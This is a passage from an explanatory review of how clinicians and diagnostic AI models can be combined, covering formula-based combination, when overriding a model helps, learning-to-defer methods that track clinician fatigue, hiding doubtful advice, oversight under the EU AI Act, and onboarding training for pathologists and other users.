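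Answering before seeing the model's advice therefore protects the clinician's judgement but doesn't teach the clinician to combine it with the model's. In the third design of the radiology experiment, participants also gave a judgement without the model first, and data from that design contributed to the estimates of both errors.

It is unclear whether clinicians take longer when they answer before seeing the model's advice. The median time per image was 139 seconds for radiologists who answered first and 152 seconds for the others, while the averages were 191 and 189 seconds. Fogliato and colleagues had too few radiologists to detect a difference of 14 seconds per case, which is how much answering first added for volunteers under time pressure in the logic-puzzle experiment. A hospital should assume that answering first takes longer in a busy department until its own timings show otherwise.

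### Letting a formula combine two separate judgements

The third remedy is to have a statistical rule, instead of the clinician, combine the two judgments. The radiologist reads the film with the clinical history but without the model, and records a probability, which the rule merges with the model's probability. Agarwal and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates a weight for each source from cases with known answers. Because it estimates both weights together, it doesn't count shared evidence twice.

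The combination had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone, which means the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 15% to 12%. The evidence for this remedy is stronger than for the other two, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated the result afterwards, and nobody used the combined probability to treat a patient. The gain over the model alone also requires a full reading by a radiologist, which took nearly three minutes per patient in the experiment.

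The rule should take less time than ordinary advice because the radiologist doesn't have to look at the prediction or reconsider. That would save the extra seven seconds per patient, or about 11 minutes over 100 patients. Giving a probability instead of a yes or no takes some time, but the experiment didn't measure that separately. The rule is therefore the easiest of the three remedies to use when workload is high, if the hospital can build it.

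To build the combining formula, the hospital needs the clinicians' and the model's answers on the same patients, along with the true diagnoses. It also needs separate weights for quiet and busy periods. A formula fitted on quiet periods would give overloaded clinicians too much weight, and one fitted on all hours together would be wrong in both periods. Radiologists might also start to exaggerate their probabilities once they know the formula will give them only partial weight, a risk that Agarwal and colleagues leave for future work. Someone also has to take responsibility for the final diagnosis, which may match neither the radiologist's opinion nor the model's.

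### When overruling the model does more harm than good

All three remedies assume that the clinician's judgement is worth adding. The model in the radiology experiment dates from 2019, and a better one leaves less room for overrides. If a model is right on 86% of cases like the one in question, the odds in its favour are about 6 to 1. A doctor should overrule it only on information that is at least six times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19. A CT scan from an hour ago that shows a normal lung may be that strong, but an impression that the patient looks well probably isn't. (The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad.)

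The overlap framework similarly predicts that if clinicians keep double counting while models improve, the model alone will eventually do better than the pair. With 50% overlap and the doctor's precision still at 1, this happens once the model's precision passes 1.41.

Few recent studies compare a clinician who has AI with the AI alone, and their results are mixed. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a dangerous folding of the bowel on children's abdominal X-rays. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* is a randomised trial in which reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles were scored from 0 to 1. The table also includes the older GPT-4 trial of diagnostic reasoning.

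| Task and measure | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Children's X-rays, sensitivity | 49.7% | 47.6% | 81.7% |
| Children's X-rays, specificity | 77.1% | 93.0% | 81.7% |
| Nerve and muscle tests, report score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The study of children's X-rays gives the clearest evidence that overriding the model's advice can reduce accuracy. With the model's help, the radiologists still missed more than half of the affected children, while the model missed fewer than one in five. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms, so a stricter threshold explains part of the difference. But they were also worse at distinguishing affected from unaffected children. Pooled d′ was about 0.7 for the radiologists alone, 1.4 with the model and 1.8 for the model alone. The advice helped them, but they would have done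 better still by always following it. Three radiologists are too few to show how common this is.

In the nerve and muscle trial, by contrast, a policy against overrides would have made the reports much worse, because physicians with the AI did as well as those without it and far better than the AI alone.

Primary care doctors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* seem to have achieved complementarity, meaning that doctors using the software were more accurate than either the doctors or the software alone. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with the software (75%) and 78 of 120 without it (65%). The software's suggestions were wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, so it would have been right in about 64% on its own, if the trial judged it by the same standard as the doctors.

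Records of routine use can't settle whether the clinician or the AI is right when they disagree. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had already seen the list, so the figure measures their agreement with it and is little evidence of who was right in the other 15.8%.

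A model's average accuracy can also mislead a doctor about an individual patient. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that models work reliably on common presentations and fail on rare ones that their training data hardly covered. The paper uses this claim to argue against automation but presents no new trial data. If the claim is right, the 19-to-1 odds apply to a typical patient and may be far too high for an unusual one.

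If doctors select a reason when they overrule the model, a hospital can also use those reasons to check which kinds of override tend to be right. Once the final diagnoses are known, it can compare overrides based on a fact the model didn't have with overrides based on a different reading of the same image. If the overrides based on a different reading are usually wrong, the hospital can require a second opinion for them, while still letting doctors overrule the model without one when they have information it lacked.

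## Dividing cases between clinician and model when the clinician's accuracy drifts

Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most chest X-rays either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, because radiologists are poor at combining the model's advice with their own judgment. They calculate this as if radiologists read equally well all day. If accuracy falls with load, the best division of cases may change during the day. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, trains systems to decide whether an expert or the model should handle each case. In 2026 researchers extended it to experts whose accuracy changes, though almost all their evidence comes from simulated experts.

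### The rule for a steady clinician

A deferral system has two parts. The classifier, h, gives the model's diagnosis h(x) for image x. The *rejector*, r, decides who answers: r(x) is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the clinician gets it. If m is the clinician's answer and y the truth, the aim of training is to minimise the expected share of errors:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(m ≠ y)]

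Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the model's mistakes count only on the cases it decides, and the clinician's only on the rest.

The best rule comes from comparing the two risks for a single image. If the model keeps the case, it should choose the likeliest diagnosis, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). If the clinician gets the case, the probability of an error is 1 − P(m = y | x). The system should therefore defer when:

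P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The system has to learn both probabilities from past cases with the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis. It can't learn by directly reducing the number of errors, because a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions and so leaves that number the same. Mou and colleagues use a substitute for the error count that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer beside the diagnoses. Training raises the score of the true diagnosis on every case and also that of "defer" whenever the clinician was right.

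With enough data, the scores rank the options by how likely each is to be right. Suppose a film has a 70% chance of showing a pneumothorax and the clinician has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. The scores for "pneumothorax", "clear" and "defer" are then 0.70/1.80, 0.30/1.80 and 0.80/1.80, or 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the film goes to the clinician. If the clinician's chance of being right falls to 60%, the scores become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model reads the film instead.

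### When the clinician's chance depends on the time

For a clinician whose accuracy drifts, the left-hand side of the rule gets a time index:

Pₜ(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

Tracking the time helps only if the clinician is sometimes more accurate than the model and sometimes less, as in the earlier example where switching by load raised accuracy from 86% to 89%. That example assumed the model was equally reliable on every case, but real models are more confident on some cases than others. A system can use these differences in confidence without data on load.

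Suppose a model reads 100 films. Its chance of being right is 97% on each of 40 films, 88% on each of another 30 and 70% on each of the last 30, and its confidence scores match these chances. The clinician is right on 92% of films when fresh and 80% when overloaded, regardless of the film, and spends half the time in each state.

| Rule | Fresh | Overloaded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides everything | 92.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
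| Model decides everything | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Clinician decides when fresh, model when overloaded | 92.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| Model always keeps the films where its chance is 88% or more | 92.8% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Model keeps films above 92% when the clinician is fresh and above 80% under overload | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.6% |

Dividing cases by the model's confidence alone achieves 91.0%, and also using the clinician's load adds only 0.6 points. Using the load would help more if the clinician's accuracy varied more. If the clinician were always right when fresh and right only half the time when overloaded, a threshold that moved with the load would score 93.1%, compared with 87.7% for the best fixed threshold.

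The last rule in the table is the best possible one under these assumptions. If a clinician's accuracy depends on the time but not on the film, the optimal deferral system is a confidence threshold that moves during the day. More elaborate methods can do better only when accuracy changes in ways that can't be predicted from the time, or when the system's own decisions affect it.

### EDA-L2D: using the clinician's recent record

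Mou and colleagues call their method EDA-L2D (expert-drift-adapted learning to defer). It estimates the clinician's current state from recent results, and handles each case in four steps:

1. An image network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers that describe it.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next, updates that summary with these numbers and with whether the clinician's last checked answer was right.
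3. The system calculates a score for each diagnosis and one for "defer".
4. If "defer" has the highest score, the clinician gets the case, and the system later records whether the answer was right. If the model keeps the case, the system learns nothing new about the clinician and carries the last result forward.

A simpler version has a separate "defer" score for each time slot and ignores recent results.

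The medical test used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy rose and fell over a working week. A system with no information about time had an average AUROC of 0.792 across 14 findings, compared with 0.837 for the timetable version and 0.836 for the recurrent version. With a weekly pattern taken from an emergency department, the three figures were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806. These systems were trained separately for each weekday. When one system covered the whole emergency department week, the timetable version did slightly better than the recurrent one (0.804 against 0.795).

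The size of these gains depends on how Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist. They took the weekly pattern from the earlier study of edits to residents' reports, although edits are a poor measure of errors. They then fitted the pattern to the accuracy range of three real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. Within that range, the drift was too small to change whether the radiologist or the model should get a case. So they doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the swings within each day by six, or by three for the emergency department. As a result, the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from chance to 100% within a week.

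Mou and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. It shows that the software can follow a large drift, but it is not evidence that a hospital would see a gain of 0.045. The need to amplify the drift suggests that the gain under ordinary drift might be almost zero.

A second test used real people's answers, though the task was labelling small photographs of ships, frogs, lorries and the like. Of 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 photographs, 18 became less accurate by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves. Mou and colleagues chose three of these 18 for the test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the recurrent version was than a system with no information about time.

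| How the worker's accuracy changed | Gain with simulated answers | Same, without feedback | Gain with real answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect for 120 photographs, then a collapse | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| Steady, with one sharp lapse and a recovery | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Improved early, declined late, then partly recovered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

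The gains carried over from simulated to real answers. But the accuracy curves used for training came from the same 200 answers that Mou and colleagues used for testing, so the system had learned in advance when each worker's accuracy would drop. Nobody tested whether a person's pattern in one session predicts their pattern in the next. The first worker failed four of ten attention checks, which looks more like giving up than fatigue.

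### Feedback adds little to a learned timetable

Withholding all feedback about the workers' answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain comes from the pattern learned in training. Feedback mattered more when a worker departed from that pattern. In one test, each simulated worker's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five photographs. Feedback then added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 without the drop.

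Even so, the timetable version handled the unexpected drop at least as well as the recurrent version. During the drop, the timetable version was ahead of the time-blind system by 2.8, 1.4 and 0.15 points, and the recurrent version was ahead of that system by 2.4, 0.7 and 0.15. The recurrent version is more clearly useful when a session runs longer than any in the training data, because the timetable has no slots for the extra cases and has to reuse its last one.

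Hospitals would also get worse feedback than these tests supplied. Delivering results only every tenth photograph cut the value of feedback for the first worker from 0.36 to 0.15 points, a bigger loss than recording 30% of the results wrongly caused. A CT scan may show within hours whether an emergency X-ray was read correctly, but a missed breast cancer can take years to appear. In most departments the results would arrive after the shift had ended, so they could improve the next month's timetable but not help with the current case.

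### FALCON: each deferral tires the clinician

EDA-L2D assumes that the clinician's fatigue doesn't depend on what the system does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead treats fatigue as caused by the system, because every case it sends makes the clinician a little less accurate on later ones. The paper's method, FALCON, therefore has to decide whether sending a case to the clinician is worth that loss of accuracy.

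The clinician's workload, ρ, is the number of cases the system has sent so far:

ρ after the case = ρ + 1 if the clinician decides it, and ρ if the model does

Accuracy, w(ρ), first rises as the clinician warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In a session of L cases:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / aL)², up to a workload of aL

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − bL)]), after that

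The clinician's accuracy starts at w₀, peaks at w_peak after aL cases and then falls towards w_base. The decline is half complete after bL cases, and k sets how steep it is. One of the example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%, with a = 0.05, b = 0.375 and k = 0.1.

If we compress this curve tenfold, to a session of ten cases with k = 1, five cases are enough to show the effect. The clinician's accuracy is then 96% after two cases, 90% after three, 83% after four and 77% after five. The figure for three cases, for example, is 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp[3 − 3.75]). Suppose the clinician has already handled two cases when five more arrive.

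| Case | Model's chance | Comparing case by case | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | Clinician, 96% | Model, 94% |
| 2 | 89% | Clinician, 90% | Model, 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Model, 95% | Model, 95% |
| 4 | 65% | Clinician, 83% | Clinician, 96% |
| 5 | 60% | Clinician, 77% | Clinician, 90% |
| Average | 80.6% | 88.2% | 92.8% |

The ordinary rule sends the first two cases to the clinician for a gain of one or two points each, but the clinician is tired by the fourth case, where the model is weak. Assigning the first two cases to the model instead raises the average by 4.6 points. FALCON has no information about the fourth and fifth cases in advance, but it learns in training how often hard cases occur and how much of the clinician's accuracy to preserve for them.

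The system learns this through reinforcement learning. It works through many simulated sessions, each with a differently shaped fatigue curve, and gets a point whenever the final answer is right. Over time, it makes more of the choices that lead to a higher total by the end of the session. A budget sets the lowest and highest number of cases the clinician may get. If the system exceeds the upper limit, a penalty on each further deferral grows until it complies, and a second penalty discourages it from deferring too few cases. Requiring the clinician to decide 55% to 65% of cases, for example, gives a coverage of about 40%. A hospital could use the lower limit to make sure its clinicians read enough cases to stay in practice.

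Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four deferral methods that assume constant accuracy. They averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage, from 0% to 100%. FALCON scored 84.1% on images of colon tissue, compared with 83.2% for the best of the other methods, and 86.1% on microscope images of mouse bone, compared with 84.6%. It led by 3.0 points on a set of everyday photographs, but this lead depended on the fatigue curve. When trained on each curve, FALCON led by 5.0 points if the simulated person tired rapidly and by 0.8 points if the person's accuracy stayed high. When accuracy stayed high, dividing the cases between the person and the model brought no improvement over giving them all to the better of the two.

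The comparison left out simple alternatives, such as a threshold that tightens as the session goes on, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from planning ahead. Mou and colleagues used the shape of FALCON's curve in one of their experiments but did not compare the two methods.

Zhang and colleagues also ran FALCON on the colon images using a decline measured in an older study of mammogram readers, where the share of cancers correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. FALCON again did best. But the English analysis of a million women found no significant fall in cancer detection over 200 cases, so such a steep decline may be unusual. FALCON also assumes no recovery within a session, and it counts only cases, not the other things that tire an emergency doctor.

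### Learning while the rota changes

EDA-L2D and FALCON need training data, or a simulation, that supplies the clinician's answer on every case. A hospital with a changing rota may have no such record for a doctor who started last week. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, describe a system that learns during use:

1. A case arrives with a list of the clinicians who are available.
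2. The system scores each possible diagnosis and each available clinician.
3. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random.
4. It finds out only whether the option it took was right.
5. It updates its scores, giving more weight to results from options it rarely takes, because it sees so few of them.

Without the random choices, the system would never learn about a clinician whose early results were poor. The chance of a random choice on case number t is 1/t^(1/3), capped at one half, so it falls to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

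Dang and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed deferral rule chosen with hindsight. They prove that, under certain conditions, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The upper bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. If one option is almost certainly the best for every case, expected regret grows no faster than the square root of T, and halving the bound takes only four times as many cases.

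The system's random choices would be unacceptable in a hospital as they stand. With a yes-or-no question and one clinician, the system can answer yes, answer no or send the case to the clinician. Under its schedule, it would choose at random in about 150 of the first 1,000 cases, so about 100 patients would get a random diagnosis. A hospital could use randomness only to send extra cases to clinicians, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

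In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with the help of three simulated experts, whose specialities and availability changed over time. It learned which expert to ask. The experiment included no clinicians or patients, and the system needs thousands of cases to learn, so it is better suited to handling a change of staff than a doctor who tires during an afternoon.

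### Withholding doubtful advice

A hospital can also leave every decision with the clinician and hide the model's advice when it is likely to do harm. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this for emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day. Another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. For each model, the researchers trained "auditors", further models that predict when its output is likely to be wrong or uncertain. The software then hid the predictions that the auditors flagged.

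The clinicians' own decisions came from hospital records, and rules simulated their responses to the model's advice. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always followed it for patients who were elderly, had a severe complaint, took many drugs or had many chronic conditions, and 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUROC, with a range where the three auditors differed.

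| Decision | Clinician alone | Model alone | All advice shown | Doubtful advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |

Hiding doubtful advice was better than showing all of it when the clinician was more accurate than the model, and worse when the model was more accurate. For discharge decisions in Boston, showing no advice would have been best. The discharge results need some caution because the study counted about half of patients as returning within 30 days, far more than is usual for emergency departments.

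If the same pattern holds for one clinician at different times, a hospital should hide doubtful advice when the department is quiet and show all of it when the clinician is overloaded. Brown and colleagues did not vary the clinicians' accuracy with workload, so this is a guess.

Like most simulations of deferral, theirs assumes that clinicians who see no advice decide as they would if the model didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). Each clinician diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure, which could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. A model gave a score for each cause. For one group, the software replaced most of the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you".

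On the diagnoses where the model was usually wrong, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw its scores and 64% when the software hid them. Hiding the scores restored most of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw a message in place of the scores missed 46% of the conditions that were present, up from 39% without AI, and made false diagnoses in 21% of the cases where the condition was absent, down from 27% without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant on its own, but there was a similar and significant rise in missed treatments.

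These rates imply that d′ stayed at about 0.9 while c rose from 0.17 to 0.35. The clinicians could tell sick patients from healthy ones just as well as before, but they had to suspect illness more strongly before diagnosing it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the message to mean that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores for the other two conditions may also have drawn their attention. The researchers chose by hand which scores to hide, so a real auditor would do worse.

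A deferral system has the same problem, since a clinician who receives a case knows the model deferred it. A hospital therefore can't predict the combined accuracy of clinician and model from clinicians' old reports alone. It has to measure how accurately clinicians read the cases the system sends them.

### Hard cases and unseen recovery

At any given moment, each simulated clinician in EDA-L2D and FALCON has the same chance of being right on every case. In practice, films that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. In the example with 100 films, the overloaded clinician is right on 80% of them, so the system sends over the 30 films on which the model has a 70% chance of being right. If the clinician is right on only 65% of those 30, the system should have left them to the model. In the photograph test, the workers' real answers did reflect how hard each picture was, and the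 gains remained. This is some reassurance, but photographs of frogs and ships are weak evidence of how well the method would work on faint fractures.

Deferral also leaves the clinician with mostly hard films instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, which may make the work more tiring. FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, and Zhang and colleagues say future versions should correct this.

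Another weakness is that the system gets the clinician's results only on the cases it defers. Suppose a doctor does badly before lunch, so the system stops deferring cases to them. The doctor comes back rested, but the last recorded result is still an error, and with no new cases there are no new results to replace it. Mou and colleagues propose occasionally deferring a case just to gather feedback.

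Estimating a doctor's accuracy from checked answers would take too long to detect a recovery within a shift. By the usual formula, about 70 checked answers give an 80% chance of telling a doctor who is right on 92% of cases from one who is right on 80%. A radiologist who reads 13 examinations an hour needs more than five hours to produce 70 answers, even if the system defers every case to the radiologist and the correct answer is available immediately. Resetting the estimate after every break of 20 minutes or more would be quicker, if the hospital's own data show that breaks restore accuracy.

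### Surveillance and oversight

A system that tracks accuracy needs a record of each clinician's errors and when they occurred. A manager could use the same record to rank staff, decide on contracts or defend a lawsuit. Mou and colleagues recommend using such records only for the deferral decision, but this restriction works only if the employer follows it.

Feedback contributes little, which suggests a safer design. If most of the benefit comes from a learned timetable, the hospital can estimate accuracy by hour and load for a whole group of clinicians and delete the names. A group timetable would take cases away from some clinicians who read as well at night as by day. It is probably still the better choice, since a single clinician's record is usually too short to give a reliable accuracy curve.

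Handing tired clinicians' cases to the model also reduces oversight when the model fails. In the example with 100 films, the model's share rises from 40% when the clinician is fresh to 70% under overload. If a new scanner made the model misread its images on a busy evening, 70 of the 100 films would go out without a human reading. The system would not detect the problem, because it treats the model's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues advise that clinicians should always be able to override the model.

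Leaving an exhausted clinician in charge is also a weak safeguard. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians can't supervise a system without enough time, information and authority to challenge it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires those who deploy them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinician with a few seconds per film would hardly meet that standard.

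According to *Medical Economics*, Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others argue in *JAMA* that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a human to correct it probably makes the results worse. Even if they are right, someone still has to check whether the AI is still consistently better. A rested clinician could read a random 5% of the model's cases the next morning, which is about four extra films for every 70 the model decides.

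### Rest breaks, caps and a threshold that changes by hour

No study has compared these deferral systems with simpler ways of dealing with fatigue. Rest breaks address the cause, need no software and leave the clinician in charge. If a 20-minute break restored a radiologist's accuracy from 80% to 92% for the next 30 films, it would prevent three or four errors and take about as long as reading four films. But there is little evidence for such a recovery. In English breast screening, readers recalled more women after a break without finding significantly more cancers. A hospital would therefore need to check how breaks affect its own staff, and it may have too many patients waiting to allow them.

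A cap on the number of cases per shift also limits fatigue, but its benefit depends on which cases fill it. In the five-case example, a cap of two filled in order of arrival would give the clinician the first two cases and score 81.2%, barely above the model alone. Reserving both places for the cases where the model is weakest would score 92.8%. FALCON's upper limit on deferrals is a cap of this second kind. A hospital without FALCON can get some of the same benefit by sending the clinician only cases where the model's confidence is well below the clinician's accuracy, so that cases with little to gain don't fill the cap.

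The most practical of these options is a confidence threshold that changes with the hour or the load. It performed as well on CheXpert as the recurrent network and needs no live record of anyone's errors. A hospital could start from a fixed division like the one in Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making*, which describes a tool that identifies when clinicians can trust a model and leaves a "Gray Zone" of cases for human review. In a test on two FDA-cleared cancer-screening algorithms, the one with the better performance figures was less safe under the strictest safety requirements, so the hospital should set the zone by the errors it can tolerate rather than by overall accuracy.

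It can then make the zone narrower when clinicians are overloaded. To do this, it needs to know how accurate they are on cases inside the zone in quiet and busy periods, and it needs evidence that the model is right as often as its confidence implies. If the two accuracies are close, or the confidence interval for the difference is wide, one threshold for the whole day will work almost as well.

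## Onboarding: teaching clinicians when to rely on the model and on themselves

A moving threshold determines which cases reach a clinician but doesn't help the clinician judge the advice that comes with them. *Onboarding* is training, before or during early use of an AI system, on when the system is right or wrong and how to work with it. If it succeeds, users accept more of the right advice (a higher s_r), less of the wrong advice (a lower s_w), or both. Researchers have tried several kinds, mostly with volunteers and trainees, with mixed results.

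### What pathologists asked for

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer. As well as reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the model was good and bad at, what its developers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions.

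*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes the training materials the team then wrote for 20 pathologists who were about to test the model. The pathologists read a set of slides before they started and got a short summary each week during the eight-week test. The slides covered the training data, the model's inputs, the specialists who had labelled the images, and the model's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists.

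Accuracy figures alone were of little use, because a pathologist who reads that the model is right on a certain share of grade 2 cancers can't act on it without knowing how often pathologists are right on the same cancers. The team's comparison showed that the model was particularly good at telling the two lowest grades apart, and could stop pathologists from grading a cancer as 2 when it was 1. The team put this on the slides as one instruction: if you can't decide between grades 1 and 2 and the model suggests 1, consider its suggestion carefully. The instruction is easy to apply at the microscope because it starts from the pathologist's own first impression. In the survey afterwards, the pathologists called it the most useful part of the training.

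Only nine of the 17 pathologists who completed the survey mentioned the instruction, despite the weekly summaries. With the model's help, those nine were right 78% of the time and the other eight 72%. Without the model, the figures were 71% and 69%, and the difference was not significant. Remembering the instruction may therefore have helped. But the team made this comparison after the fact, and pathologists who take training seriously may also pay more attention to the model.

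Writing the slides also exposed gaps in what the developers knew. Pathologists asked how well the model worked on crushed tissue, and the team couldn't say, because nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. Different engineers knew about different odd mistakes, such as the model marking half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy. A hospital can ask a vendor the same questions before it buys. An especially useful one, from Cai and colleagues, is what information a doctor would normally consider that the model doesn't receive.

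### Finding the cases where people rely wrongly

Cai and colleagues found their instruction by comparing pathologists and model grade by grade. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search with a method that has five steps:

1. Some people do the task alone, and some do it with the AI but without training. The software records their answers and whether they used the AI's answer. The right answers are already known.
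2. An existing network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. The software adds the AI's output to the list.
3. The software searches for a region, meaning a group of neighbouring cases, in which people would make fewer errors if they always used the AI's answer or always ignored it.
4. A language model describes the region in words.
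5. New users learn the description and the advice that goes with it, through examples and feedback.

The search in step 3 looks for the largest gain:

gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule

Suppose 60 of a hospital's archived X-rays show a wrist in a plaster cast. Doctors alone are right on 48 of them and the model on 36. With the model, doctors adopt its answer half the time, whether or not it is right, so they get about 42 right. Following the rule "ignore the model on wrists in plaster" would bring them back to 48, a gain of six. The software then searches for the next region among the errors that would remain if doctors followed this rule. It rejects regions that are too small or too large to teach, and those where the better choice varies too much from case to case.

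The description in step 4 has to distinguish cases inside the region from those outside it. The language model writes a first version from captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside. The software then finds the outside case that fits this version best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds their captions to the set, and prompts the model for a new version. In one example, the region contained photographs of empty motorways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. Two rounds later, the description included the words "clear and uncongested".

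Training starts with a one-page card that lists the AI's inputs, its training data, and the average accuracy of the AI and of people. Users then take a lesson on each region. In each lesson, they answer one case while seeing the AI's answer and learn whether they were right and whether the AI was. They then see the region's description, the advice, both accuracies in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

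In an earlier version of the method, Mozannar and colleagues chose the examples but left users to work out what the cases in each region had in common. Only half of the users described the regions correctly, and those users did significantly better at the task. This may be because more able users are better at both describing the regions and doing the task, but the result was still a good reason to supply the descriptions.

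The software doesn't always find the regions that matter. Mozannar and colleagues tested it with simulated people and a simulated AI, so they knew which regions each was good at. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the known regions, the regions the software found scored 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for exam questions. A hospital that uses the method should have a specialist check that each region makes clinical sense.

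### Road images and exam questions

In the main experiment, online participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs per condition. In a second experiment, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an old language model. When a case fell into one of the regions, some groups also saw a recommendation beside the AI's answer, telling them to use or ignore that answer. Everyone saw the one-page card, so the experiments measure what the lessons and recommendations add to it.

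| Condition | Road images: accuracy | Seconds per image | Exam questions: accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| With AI and lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| With AI and recommendations only | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |

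On the road images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, with an interval from about 2 to 9. People with lessons were also faster, and about 4 points more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone. It is less clear which part of the lessons improved accuracy. Another group, which practised with feedback on regions from a different method but got no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

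The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, so following it was usually right, and its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already gave participants a warning. Recommendations without lessons seemed to do harm, lowering accuracy by 5.2 points and adding 6 seconds per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.10), and on the road images accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the same kind of recommendation, also not a significant difference. The safest conclusion is that a message telling users when to trust the AI can't replace training.

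The two experiments suggest that lessons of this kind help most when the user and the AI are about equally accurate overall but do well on different cases. When the model is far better on nearly every case, users have less to learn about when to overrule it. The evidence is thin, since the experiments covered only two tasks and included no clinicians, but it is consistent with the fact that overruling the model improves accuracy only when the user is right and the model is wrong.

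### Practice on a model that is always right

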